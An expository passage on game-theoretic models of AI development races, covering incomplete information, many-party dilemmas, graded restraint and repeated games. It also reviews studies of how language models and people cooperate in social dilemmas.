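Abraham et al. and Roussel et al. assume that both sides hold the same view of the danger. Real developers may have different estimates and keep them private, which game theorists call incomplete information. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) traces its modern treatment to work John Harsanyi published in 1967 and 1968. Under incomplete information, a rational player's choice depends on its beliefs about the payoffs, about the other player's beliefs, about what the other player thinks it believes, and so on.

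Suppose that a second racer adds no danger and that each developer sticks to its own estimate of q, either 0.10 (an optimist) or 0.25 (a pessimist). An optimist always races. A pessimist would pause if it were at least 75% sure that its rival would too. If each developer thinks there is a 30% chance that the other is an optimist, a pessimist can be at most 70% sure of this, so it races. Two pessimists therefore race, with an expected payoff of −2 each, although a joint pause would have given each of them 4. Neither has misperceived the other's aims, since the 30% estimate may be accurate.

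Even much smaller doubts about the payoffs can determine which equilibrium players reach in a Stag Hunt. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, Carlsson and van Damme (1993) studied games in which chance determines the payoffs and each player sees them with a slight private error. They proved that in two-by-two games, as the errors shrink towards zero, rational players end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium. In a symmetric Stag Hunt, the risk-dominant action is the better choice against a rival equally likely to choose either action, which makes it safer for a player that might be wrong about its rival.

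The worked example shows how this happens if a second racer raises the probability of catastrophe by half (r = 1.5q). Racing is dominant when q is below 0.20, and pausing is dominant when q is above 0.30. Between those values the game is a Stag Hunt, and both equilibria would be possible if both developers knew q exactly.

Suppose each developer runs its own safety tests, gets an estimate that is very slightly off, and can't see its rival's result. A developer with an estimate just above 0.20 thinks its rival's is about equally likely to be lower or higher. A rival with an estimate below 0.20 will race. This close to 0.20, pausing is the better choice only if the rival is almost certain to pause, so the developer races too. Its rival can reason the same way, so a developer with a slightly higher estimate must also expect racing, and the range in which both race spreads upwards. By the same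 logic, the range in which both pause spreads downwards from 0.30.

The two ranges meet where a developer who thinks the rival is equally likely to pause or race is indifferent between the two. Pausing gains 20q − 4 if the rival pauses and loses 3 − 10q if the rival races, and the gain equals the loss at q = 7/30, or about 0.233. At q = 0.22, then, both developers race, choosing the "safer" equilibrium even though it carries the greater risk of catastrophe. Each expects −3.6, although both can be almost certain that they are in a Stag Hunt and that a joint pause would give them 4.

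This result depends on several conditions:

- **Each action must be dominant for some possible payoffs.** If r equals q, racing is always the best reply to racing, so pausing is never dominant. Two developers that race whatever their estimates are then in equilibrium at every q, even above 0.35, where pausing is risk-dominant.
- **The doubts must be private.** If a trusted institute publishes a single estimate and both developers rely on it, each knows what the other believes. Both equilibria of the Stag Hunt are then possible again.
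- **Each developer must become more willing to pause as its rival does.** In Chicken the reverse is true, so the chain of reasoning breaks down.
- **The developers must be on their own.** Morris and Shin treat the result as a benchmark, since repeated dealings, institutions or honest messages may help players to do better.

Frankel, Morris and Pauzner (2000) extended the theorem to games with any number of players and actions, provided that each player's incentive to choose a higher action grows as others choose higher actions. Small private errors still lead to a single outcome in these larger games, but which outcome may depend on the exact pattern of the errors.

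## Conflicts with more than two parties

Cobben and colleagues would study a many-party conflict with a two-player game, which covers the choices of two parties while everyone else's stay fixed. The many-player dilemmas they have in mind include public goods games, in which people contribute to something that benefits the whole group, and commons problems, in which people share a resource that each of them can overuse. But the two-player game can change when the other parties change their choices, and even if it never changes, it can be the wrong game for studying the larger conflict.

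### A standard that needs three adopters

Suppose five AI labs must each decide, at the same time, whether to adopt a safety standard. The standard works only if at least three labs adopt it. If it works, all five get a payoff of 6, including any that declined. Adopting reduces a lab's payoff by 2.

Two of the five labs, A and B, have no reason to adopt the standard if none of the other three does, because it will fail whatever A and B do.

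| | B adopts | B declines |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts** | −2, −2 | −2, 0 |
| **A declines** | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

If one of the others adopts the standard, A and B can make it work only by both adopting it. Their game is then a Stag Hunt in which T and P are both 0.

| | B adopts | B declines |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts** | 4, 4 | −2, 0 |
| **A declines** | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

If two of the other parties adopt, only one more adopter is needed, and A and B would each prefer that the other adopt. This is a form of Chicken in which R (the payoff when both adopt) and S (the payoff for adopting when the other doesn't) are both 4.

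| | B adopts | B declines |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts** | 4, 4 | 4, 6 |
| **A declines** | 6, 4 | 0, 0 |

If all three of the others adopt, the standard works without A and B, so adopting is redundant.

| | B adopts | B declines |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts** | 4, 4 | 4, 6 |
| **A declines** | 6, 4 | 6, 6 |

None of the four slices is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Declining is dominant when none or all of the other three labs adopt, but in both cases A and B do better if both decline than if both adopt. The ties arise because one lab's choice often makes no difference to whether the standard works. If each adopter also gave all five labs a tiny extra benefit, the ties would break, and the slices would be, in order, Deadlock, Stag Hunt, Chicken and Deadlock.

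If labs don't randomize, the full game has an equilibrium in which nobody adopts and others in which exactly three labs do. Three adopters also give the highest total, 24, compared with 20 if all five adopt. At that outcome, the two-player game a tester gets depends on which pair of labs the tester picks. Two adopters are in the Stag Hunt, an adopter and a holdout are in Chicken, and the two holdouts are in the game where adopting is redundant.

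The labs all choose at once, so none of them knows which slice it is in, and each must weigh probabilities that no single slice contains. A lab's decision changes the outcome only if exactly two of the other four adopt. Adopting lowers its payoff by 2 and raises it by 6 in that case, so it should adopt only if the probability of exactly two others adopting is above one third. If each of the others adopts independently with probability p, that probability is 6p²(1 − p)². When p is 0.5, it is 37.5%, so the lab should adopt. When p is 0.3 or 0.7, it is only 26%, so the lab should decline, because at 0.3 too few others are likely to adopt and at 0.7 enough probably will without it.

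### A public good that no pair would fund

Suppose that four labs can each contribute 1 to shared safety research, and that each contribution returns 0.4 to every lab, including the contributor. If all four contribute, each gets back 1.6, a net gain of 0.6. But a lab gets back only 0.4 from its own contribution, so not contributing is the dominant strategy. The four labs face the same problem as the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

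If the other two labs contribute nothing, the slice between A and B is:

| | B contributes | B doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **A contributes** | −0.2, −0.2 | −0.6, 0.4 |
| **A doesn't** | 0.4, −0.6 | 0, 0 |

This is Deadlock, since two labs that contribute alone lose 0.2 each. If the other two labs also contribute, every payoff in the table rises by 0.8 and the game is still Deadlock. The two-lab table therefore misrepresents the conflict even though it shows the same game whatever the other two labs do.

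The error would also affect the scoring. GT-HarmBench scores a pair of choices by the two players' combined payoff, so the best-scoring outcome here is for neither lab to contribute. Each contribution lowers the pair's combined payoff by 0.2 but raises that of the two labs outside the slice by 0.8, a gain the score would not include.

The slice preserves the dilemma if the return per member, m, is high enough. Contributing is individually unprofitable when m is below 1, and two labs gain by contributing together when m is above 0.5, so the slice is a Prisoner's Dilemma between those values. A group of n labs, however, gains from full contribution whenever m is above 1/n. With four labs, the slice is Deadlock but the group still has a dilemma when m is between 0.25 and 0.5. With 100 labs, that range is 0.01 to 0.5, so slices become less reliable as the group grows.

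### Counting the cooperators

In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, Thomas Schelling (1973) showed how to represent all the players in a game at once without drawing a table for every pair. The title's helmets come from a magazine story about hockey players who didn't wear helmets because the others didn't, though one of them said nobody would mind if the league made them compulsory.

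When one of five labs makes its decision, the other four can have chosen in 2⁴ = 16 different ways. Schelling assumes that the players are identical, so only the number of cooperators matters, and the 16 cases shrink to five. Each diagram then has two curves, which show a player's payoff from each action as the number of other cooperators rises. For the safety standard, the points on the curves are:

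| Other labs that adopt | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from adopting | −2 | −2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Payoff from declining | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Adopting is the better choice only in the middle column. Schelling describes a similar pattern for committee meetings, where attending is a waste of time if too few people will come to make a quorum and unnecessary if plenty will.

Schelling defines a many-player Prisoner's Dilemma by four conditions:

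- Everyone has the same two options and the same payoffs.
- Everyone has the same dominant action.
- Everyone does better the more of the others cooperate, meaning that they choose the dominated action.
- There is a number k, greater than 1, such that cooperators do better than if nobody had cooperated once there are at least k of them, but not before.

The safety standard fails the second condition because neither action is dominant. The public good meets all four with k = 3, since three contributors each get back 1.2 for the 1 they put in, while two would each get back only 0.8. Its slice is misleading because, when everyone else defects, two players are in a Prisoner's Dilemma only if k is 2.

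How k changes with the size of the group depends on the problem. Schelling's whalers can build a lighthouse once enough of them share the cost, however many others use the light for free. An agreement to limit their catch depends instead on how many whalers stay outside it, because enough unrestrained whalers would leave the others with nothing to gain from restraint. Shared safety research resembles the lighthouse, while a pause in AI development is closer to the whaling limit.

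The number of players can change the kind of game. Suppose a lab gets 2x − 3 if it joins a safety agreement and x if it stays out, where x is the number of other labs that join.

| Other labs that join | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from joining | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Payoff from staying out | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

With two labs, the game is Deadlock, because each gets −1 if both join and 0 if neither does. With three labs, staying out is still dominant, but each gets 1 if all of them join, so the game is a many-player Prisoner's Dilemma. With five, a lab whose four rivals have joined gets 5 by joining and 4 by staying out. Everyone joining is then an equilibrium, as in a Stag Hunt, but so is nobody joining. Schelling used diagrams of this kind to argue that the Prisoner's Dilemma has no special status once there are many players. Because the type of game can change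 with the number of players, results from races among three to five AI models may not hold for a different number.

Commons problems can differ from the Prisoner's Dilemma in another way. In Schelling's version, herders choose between two pastures, and anyone who moves to the second reduces crowding on the first but increases it on the second. The herders' total output might rise if some of them moved, but those who moved could be worse off no matter how many went with them. They would need compensation from the herders who stayed, and a two-by-two table doesn't include that option.

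Schelling also relaxed the assumption of identical players by ranking people according to how many others must cooperate before they will. Suppose five labs will adopt a standard once 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 others have, respectively. The first lab adopts, which brings in the second, and so on until all five have adopted. If the first lab instead waits for one other, none of them adopts. A two-player slice covering only the last two labs would not show that their choices depend on this small change in the first lab's threshold.

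A two-player game can still describe a large group if the group consists of two blocs that each act as one. Schelling found that when the players in a many-player Prisoner's Dilemma form two equal blocs, the game between the blocs can take any of four forms. Cooperation may be dominant for each bloc, defection may be dominant as in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, each bloc may want to match the other, or each may want to do the opposite of the other.

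If the four labs in the public goods example form two blocs of two, the payoffs per lab are T = 0.8, R = 0.6, P = 0 and S = −0.2, which is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Treating the labs as blocs therefore keeps the dilemma that the pairwise slice lost. But if six labs form two blocs of three, each bloc's contributions return 1.2 to each of its own members, more than the 1 each member contributes, so contributing becomes dominant. The RAND model of a race between two countries treats each country as a bloc, which is reasonable only if each government can make its developers act together.

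### Coalitions

Schelling's two blocs have fixed membership, but parties to a real conflict can often change partners. In the lecture notes *The Core*, Narahari (2012) analyses a game in which three players must divide 300 and any two can outvote the third and take it all. The core of such a game is the set of divisions that no coalition can improve on for its own members.

Here the core is empty, meaning that however the 300 is divided, some pair could do better on its own. If the shares are x₁, x₂ and x₃, each of x₁ + x₂, x₁ + x₃ and x₂ + x₃ must be at least 300 to prevent this. Adding the three conditions counts each share twice, so 2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) must be at least 900. The shares must therefore total at least 450, which is more than the 300 available.

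Suppose three players start with 100 each. Players 1 and 2 can cut out player 3 and take 150 each. Player 3 can then offer 200 to player 1 and keep 100. That would leave player 2 with nothing, so player 2 would gain by offering player 3 more than 100. *Effective Coalitions and the Core*, which works through the first two of these steps, predicts that such negotiations will keep cycling without a result.

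That prediction claims more than the mathematics supports. Narahari cites two cautions from the game theorist Roger Myerson. Partners with a binding agreement may be unable to leave it for a better offer, and partners without one may turn the offer down for fear that later bargaining will leave them worse off than they are now.

Other ways of solving the game do select a division. *Stable Sets, Bargaining Set, and Shapley Value*, a chapter of Osborne and Rubinstein's 1994 textbook on game theory, applies the kernel, which requires that every objection a player can raise to a division has an equally strong counter-objection. If the shares are unequal, the player with the least can threaten to join the middle player and exclude the one with the most, who has no equally strong threat. Only the equal split meets the requirement. Whether three developers bargaining over a standard would settle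 on equal terms or keep switching partners therefore depends on what holds agreements together, which the payoffs alone don't specify.

A pairwise slice holds the third player's choice fixed, so it can't represent bargaining in which that player's counter-offer upsets each deal. Benchmarks with several negotiating parties can include the counter-offer.

### Rivals who care about coming out ahead

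Extra parties can also make cooperation easier. States may care less about how much they gain from a deal than about whether a rival gains more, which political scientists call a concern for relative gains. Realists, who emphasise competition for power among states with no government above them, see this concern as a major obstacle to cooperation. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, agrees that it is an obstacle between two states and a good reason to describe their relations as a Prisoner's Dilemma, but argues that it matters much less among more than two competitors.

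A country that cares about relative gains might refuse a deal when it has one rival but accept the same deal when it has several. Suppose a deal would give country A a gain of 2 and country B a gain of 3, and that A values its own gain minus the average gain of its rivals. If B is the only rival, the deal is worth 2 − 3 = −1 to A, which refuses it. If A has four rivals and the other three gain nothing, the four rivals' average gain is 0.75, and the deal is worth 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 to A. Refusing also becomes riskier, because B can make the same deal with country C. A would then gain nothing while its rivals gained 1.25 on average.

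The calculation assumes that A weighs all its rivals equally. If A cares only about B, adding other countries changes nothing. Snidal makes a related exception, accepting that relative gains may still affect the pattern of cooperation when a few states matter most. The AI race could fall under that exception if the United States and China each see the other as their only serious rival.

Joseph Grieco, a realist, objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument. In their exchange, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Snidal replied by proving the main result again without the disputed assumptions.

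Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, challenged two further assumptions, arguing that states compare percentage gains rather than absolute ones and that new states now arise mainly when existing ones break up. A gain of 2 is 2% for a state with an economy of 100 but 10% for a breakaway state with an economy of 20, so a large partner that compares percentages could have more reason to avoid cooperating after a break-up than before it. Mosher finds that, under these assumptions, concern for relative gains can still inhibit cooperation in many conditions as the number of states grows.

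Even if Snidal is right, a large group may struggle to cooperate for other reasons. The economist Mancur Olson conjectured that only a small number of countries can sustain full cooperation through an agreement that no outside authority enforces. *A Theory of International Co-operation* proves this for a many-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which payoffs change linearly with the number of cooperators. The limit depends on the problem. It can be below three countries or high enough to include all 200 or so of the world's countries, but it is that high only when the gains from cooperation are small.

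## Actions that vary by degree

In the public goods example, each lab contributed either 1 or nothing. Real developers often choose amounts, such as how many weeks to test a model or how much computing power to use for safety research. A two-by-two table keeps only two of those amounts, which can change whether the game contains a dilemma.

### One game, two tables

Suppose developers A and B each choose a level of restraint between 0 (racing at full speed) and 1 (a complete pause). If A chooses a and B chooses b, A gets 3b + a − 2a² and B gets 3a + b − 2b². A little restraint benefits the developer that exercises it, perhaps because customers value a well-tested product, but the drawback (2a² for A) grows faster than the benefit (a).

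A has no control over 3b, so it does best by maximising a − 2a². The slope is 1 − 4a, which is zero at a = 0.25. This is A's best choice whatever B does, and the same holds for B, so in the only equilibrium both choose 0.25 and get 0.875 each. But A's restraint also adds 3a to B's payoff, so it raises their combined payoff by 4a − 2a², which is highest at a = 1. If both pause completely, each gets 2.

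An analyst who offers the developers only 0 or 1 gets this table:

| | B chooses 1 | B chooses 0 |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses 1** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A chooses 0** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so neither developer shows any restraint in equilibrium. In the full game, both would show partial restraint even without an agreement. Leaving this out exaggerates what an agreement could achieve. A joint pause would gain each developer 1.125 over the equilibrium of the full game, compared with 2 in the table.

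With a choice of 0 or 0.25, the conflict disappears:

| | B chooses 0.25 | B chooses 0 |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses 0.25** | 0.875, 0.875 | 0.125, 0.75 |
| **A chooses 0** | 0.75, 0.125 | 0, 0 |

This is No Conflict, with 0.25 as the dominant choice, although the full game contains a joint pause that both developers would prefer but neither would choose alone. A developer that cares only about its own payoff picks 0 from the first table and 0.25 from the second. A tester who scored it against the socially optimal outcome would rate it entirely uncooperative on the first table and entirely cooperative on the second.

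If players can choose between only two levels of restraint in this game, the higher level is dominant when the two add up to less than 0.5, and the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when they add up to more. Limiting the choice to 0.25 and 1 would preserve both the equilibrium and the joint optimum, but an analyst has to solve the full game to know to use those levels.

Other payoffs show that a table with only the two extremes can also invent a dilemma or conceal one.

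| A's payoff | Each developer's own best choice | Best choice for the pair | Game if the only options are 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3b + a − 2a² | 0.25 | 1 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 12b up to b = 0.25, then a constant 3; plus a − 2a² | 0.25 | 0.25 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 3b + a − 5a² | 0.1 | 0.4 | Deadlock |

In the middle row, a quarter of full restraint by one developer gives its rival all the protection that restraint can provide, as might happen if basic testing caught every serious fault. Both developers already reach the best joint result, 3.125 each, by following their own interests. But the payoffs at the extremes are the same as in the first table, so an analyst who looked only at those would mistake the game for a Prisoner's Dilemma.

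In the bottom row, restraint lowers a developer's payoff more, and a complete pause would leave each developer with −1, worse than the 0 from an unrestrained race. The analyst would conclude that there is nothing to negotiate, even though each developer would get 0.8 instead of 0.35 if both raised their restraint from 0.1 to 0.4. Wagner's advice to suspect Deadlock therefore needs some care when the table includes only an extreme form of cooperation.

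Real players may not choose the level that is best for them either. In *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good*, Keser (1995) tested people in a game where the dominant choice was a partial contribution, as in the first row, and they contributed significantly more than that.

### How the menu changes behaviour

In the dictator game, one person decides how to divide some money with a stranger. The stranger makes no choice, so the dictator's decision cannot depend on a guess about what the stranger will do. Economists have often read gifts in this game as evidence that people care about others' payoffs.

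List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, paired students at the University of Maryland, gave each student $5, and gave one student in each pair, the dictator, another $5. In the standard version, the dictator could give the other student any part of the extra $5 in steps of 50 cents. In other versions, the dictator could also take money from the other student. In one version, both students had first earned their money by sorting mail for half an hour.

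| Dictator's options | Dictators | Share who gave | Average transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Give or take up to $5, earned money | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

Adding the option to take a single dollar halved the share of dictators who gave anything, although every gift was still available. A fixed concern for the stranger's payoff would not easily explain this. Someone who gives a dollar prefers that to giving nothing, and the chance to take a dollar should not reverse that preference. List suggests that people infer from the available options which social norm applies. When giving nothing is the most selfish option, people feel pressure to give, but when they could have taken money, giving nothing looks acceptable. When the money was earned, 66% of the dictators neither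 gave nor took.

Bardsley (2008), in *Dictator game giving*, also found that an option to take money could reverse people's generosity, and leans towards the less flattering explanation that participants give in the standard game because the experiment seems to call for it. List acknowledges that the Maryland experiment cannot identify the mechanism. Under either explanation, a tester needs to know which other options were available before reading a choice as generous. The same may be true of restraint, since 0.25 is the most restrained option in one of the tables above but shows fairly little restraint on the full scale.

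Replacing two options with a graded choice also changes behaviour in experiments, though the direction varies. In *Cooperation in multiplayer dilemmas*, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) had 142 people play repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas in groups of two to nine. Some could only cooperate or defect, while others set their level of cooperation with a slider. In one version, a player's payoff, in rescaled units, was twice the others' average cooperation minus the player's own. Zero cooperation is then the dominant choice and full cooperation is best for the group, with or without the slider.

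The slider therefore left the basic dilemma intact, but people cooperated much less. For pairs with those payoffs, the study's regression implies a drop of about 25 percentage points midway through a session. The gap was smaller in large groups, which seldom cooperated even with two options. Players could have used the slider to build trust by starting low and raising their cooperation together, but too few were willing to go first. *Does the size of the action set matter for cooperation?* (Gangadharan and Nikiforakis, 2009) likewise found that groups of four cooperated more when they had fewer options.

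Camera, Kim and Rojo Arjona (2022), in *Choice Flexibility and Long-Run Cooperation*, found the opposite among strangers. Their 384 participants took turns giving up as many as 6 points to provide a partner with a larger benefit. In groups of 12 with changing, anonymous partners, people who could give up only 0 or 6 points reached 44% of the maximum effort. With steps of half a point, they reached 58%, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Effort rose to 62%, a clearly significant increase, when even a small effort brought a large benefit, but stayed at 43% when only a large effort did. The extra choices did not raise effort in fixed pairs, which averaged 81% with two options.

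Camera and colleagues attribute the improvement to a fall in the number of people who never cooperated, since a moderate effort let them take part without risking everything. That would matter most among strangers, who cannot reward or punish a particular partner. But the studies differ in many other ways, including whether players move at the same time or in turn, so this explanation does not settle why their results conflict. A tester also cannot correct a score from a two-option game by adding or subtracting a standard amount.

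### When an equal split passes for cooperation

A graded scale gives a tester more information but makes cooperation harder to recognise, because someone who chooses the middle may have weighed the consequences or just picked a natural-looking number.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) investigated this with a game about collective risk. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, they put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool and keep the rest. If the pool ends below 120 units, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with probability p. An equal split of the target is 20 units per player, or 2 per round.

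If all six pay that share, each keeps 20 for certain. If nobody pays, each keeps 40 with probability 1 − p, for an expected payoff of 40(1 − p). Reaching the target is better for the group only when p is above one half. When p is zero, missing the target carries no risk, so any contribution is a loss.

The study covered 3,950 games and five models. In the main test, six copies of one model played together at 11 levels of risk from 0 to 1, with ten games at each level.

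| Model | Average contribution at zero risk | Games that reached the target, all risk levels | Expected payoff, all risk levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 5.0 |

The best possible payoff, averaged over the same levels of risk, is 25.5. All the models except Grok 4.20 contributed close to an equal share at every positive level of risk. People in the original experiment responded more to the level of risk. They reached the target in half of their games when p was 0.9 and in none when it was 0.1.

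At low risk, a very cautious player might still pay 20 units to avoid any chance of losing everything. When p is zero, neither caution nor concern for the group can explain paying, because the money helps nobody. Yet every model except GPT-5.6 Luna paid. A tester who ran only the high-risk games would have seen Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite cooperate perfectly and would not have learned that it contributes the same amount when it has no reason to.

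The prompt mentioned the equal split twice, once as an average of 2 per player per round and once in an example of what a player would keep. Huynh and colleagues removed both hints and found that no model contributed less. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite still contributed exactly 2 per round, which it could calculate by dividing the target by the number of players and rounds. Qwen3-235B's average contribution rose from 18.4 to 34.7, and Grok 4.20's rose from 35.1 to 40, the maximum. The hints had apparently reduced how much those two models contributed, but they were not the reason that the models contributed at all.

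Stating a goal had a larger effect. When the prompt specified that only the player's own final cash mattered, average contributions at zero risk fell below 2 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and below 5 for Qwen3-235B. But only GPT-5.6 Luna then responded strongly to the level of risk, contributing 7.7 units when p was 0.1 and 20.1 when it was 0.9. The original prompt gave the models no goal, so some of their apparent cooperation may have been a guess about what they were supposed to do.

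Lack of understanding does not fully explain the models' contributions. When asked separately which plan would earn more on average, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna usually answered correctly and adjusted their answers to the risk, but their contributions hardly changed. In another 1,000 games, one model played with five scripted partners. It chose the most profitable course in only 186 games, and in all 186 that course was the equal split.

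The study also shows that average contribution is a poor measure of cooperation. Qwen3-235B usually paid 2 per round for nine rounds and nothing in the last. Its total was about 90% of an equal share, but its groups almost always missed the target. Grok 4.20 contributed the most and always reached the target, but it earned the least because it kept paying after the pool was full. Earnings within a group are also a poor measure because, unless a catastrophe is certain to follow a missed target, whoever pays less expects to earn more, even if the shortfall ruins the group.

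An exact equal split also leaves no margin for error. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite never missed the target, but when Qwen3-235B replaced one of them, the group reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 or Grok 4.20, which tended to contribute more than their share, could still reach the target after the same replacement.

Stronger models may respond better to risk, since the five tested are ones that companies might use to run many agents at once, and the versions of Qwen and Grok had no reasoning mode. The players also had to add up the pool themselves, so arithmetic mistakes could account for some of the wasted payments. Neither problem explains why models contributed when the prompt gave the risk as 0%.

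Testers can reduce the ambiguity by choosing payoffs that make the obvious numbers wrong. In the restraint game with the higher cost, a developer's own best choice is 0.1 and the best joint choice is 0.4. A model that always picks 0, 0.5 or 1 would match neither.

### When two options are enough

Some decisions do have only two options. A state either signs a treaty or doesn't. A developer either publishes a model's weights (the numbers produced by training that are needed to run the model) or keeps them private. Once others have copied the weights, the developer cannot take them back, so it cannot scale back the release.

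Even then, the table covers only the decision to sign or publish. States also choose how strict a treaty's terms should be and how fully to comply after signing. A developer chooses how long to test a model before publishing it, and may publish a weaker model while holding back its best. If the parties' interests clash over those choices, a table about signing or publishing has the wrong options. Sorting complex policies into cooperative and defecting ones is a separate difficulty.

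Two options can also represent the incentives in a graded choice if nobody would want anything in between. In the public goods example, a lab gains the same amount from each unit it holds back, so it does best by contributing nothing, while the group does best when everyone contributes fully. The equilibrium and the best joint outcome are therefore both at the extremes. The slider experiment had the same structure under one set of payoffs, but people still behaved differently when they could choose a middle level. A table with two options may represent the incentives in such a conflict well, but a tester who wants to predict behaviour would still need to offer the intermediate choices.

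## Repetition and consequences that build up

Developers release new models repeatedly, and each developer can respond to what its rivals did last time. Cobben and colleagues argue that a single round already contains the conflict between individual and collective interest. This holds when the same round repeats, though a single round still doesn't settle how the players will behave. When each round changes the situation for the next, a single round may not contain the conflict at all.

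### Permanent retaliation

Suppose A and B repeatedly play a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and the game has no fixed end. Let δ be the weight a player gives to the next round relative to the current one. If a player cares equally about every round, δ is the probability that there will be another. Both players use grim trigger, a strategy of cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting forever.

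A player who keeps cooperating gets R in every round, for a total of R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ). A player who defects now gets T once and P in every later round, for a total of T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation is therefore worthwhile if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Here the threshold for δ is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. With the same stage game, cooperating is worth 15 and defecting 9 when δ = 0.8, but cooperating is worth 4 and defecting about 5.3 when δ = 0.25.

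A long future doesn't remove the need for trust. If δ is 0.8 and each player must choose between grim trigger and constant defection, the totals are:

| | B uses grim trigger | B always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses grim trigger** | 15, 15 | 4, 9 |
| **A always defects** | 9, 4 | 5, 5 |

The choice between grim trigger and always defecting is a Stag Hunt. A gains 6 by choosing grim trigger if B does too and loses 1 if B always defects, so A should choose it if B is at least 14% likely to do the same. At δ = 0.6, the required probability is 50%. In a single round, A would have no selfish reason to cooperate even if it were certain that B would.

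The calculation assumes that the victim of a defection can punish the defector. If Hunter Ash is right that a paused side cannot retaliate against a superintelligence, a developer that breaks a joint pause may never face a later round, so the formula gives it no reason to keep the pause.

Cooperation also becomes harder to explain if the players know which round is the last. Neither can be punished later for defecting in that round, so both defect. Nothing they do in the round before can then affect the last one, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In practice, people follow this reasoning only part of the way. *A Continuous Dilemma* (Friedman and Oprea, 2012) reviews experiments with ten rounds in which most people, even after practice, cooperated early on. Cooperation started to break down around the fifth round and was rare after the eighth.

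What players know about when the game will end therefore affects how a tester should score them. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), AI models played 15 rounds with the payoffs used above, but the prompt told them nothing about the game's length. The researchers first judged the models by the standard for a game with a known end, which counts all cooperation as a mistake. They later withdrew that standard because conditional cooperation can be an equilibrium when players expect the game to continue. The models' average cooperation rates, which ranged from 89% to 95%, had been judged a failure of reasoning but may have been sensible play.

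### Why the folk theorem predicts so little

Grim trigger is only one of many equilibria in a repeated game. Under the folk theorem, if the players are patient enough, an equilibrium exists for every set of average payoffs that they could reach through some pattern of play and that gives each player more than it can guarantee itself. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can guarantee itself only P, since it can always defect and its rival can always defect in return.

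Constant defection is an equilibrium too, however patient the players are. So is a lopsided arrangement in which A cooperates in every round and B in every second round. With the payoffs above, A averages 1.5 per round and B averages 4. A tolerates this because defecting would set off permanent mutual defection, worth only 1 per round, and a δ of 0.85 is high enough that neither player gains by deviating. Someone who knew the payoffs and δ exactly still couldn't tell whether two developers would cooperate, race, or settle into a pattern where one exploits the other.

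People playing under identical rules do reach very different outcomes. Montero-Porras, Grujić and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring strategies from observations in long iterated Prisoner's dilemma experiments*, had 188 people in Brussels play 100 rounds with T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, without telling them the number of rounds. Of the 92 who kept the same partner throughout, 30 experienced mostly mutual cooperation, 30 mostly mutual defection and 32 a mixture.

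Players also needed time to settle into a strategy. Montero-Porras and colleagues conclude that experiments with fewer than 25 rounds mainly capture people learning the game. Two participants explored for 25 rounds, defected against their partners for the next 50, and found a way to cooperate only in the last 25. A tester who stopped at round 75 would have concluded that these two never learned to cooperate.

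### Partners and strangers

The other 96 people in Brussels got a new partner in every round. Someone who won't meet a partner again cannot reward or punish that partner later, so theory predicts less cooperation. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) reports that cooperation averaged 56.1% with fixed partners and 28.5% with changing ones. Both groups had the same payoff table, so a test that specified only the table would have left out whatever halved the rate. In a questionnaire afterwards, 80% of those with a fixed partner said the other player's last move had influenced them, compared with 52% of those who changed partners.

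Gao and Raffo gave the same payoffs to five small open models, labelling cooperation blue and defection yellow. None reproduced the human pattern. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round under both conditions, and Falcon 7B cooperated in more than 87% of rounds. Gemma 7B's cooperation rate fell only from 93% to 88%. Llama 3.1 8B and Phi Mini MoE cooperated more with changing partners, and Phi's rate rose from 28% to 50%.

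The comparison has several weaknesses. These models are far less capable than today's leading models, and the prompt told them to act as human decision-makers with a limited ability to work out the best strategy. In the condition with changing partners, each model faced an agent without a memory, so the conditions differed in more than the partner's identity. The experiment also needs repeating, because 100 rounds between two agents form one connected history, and a different opening could have led to a different outcome.

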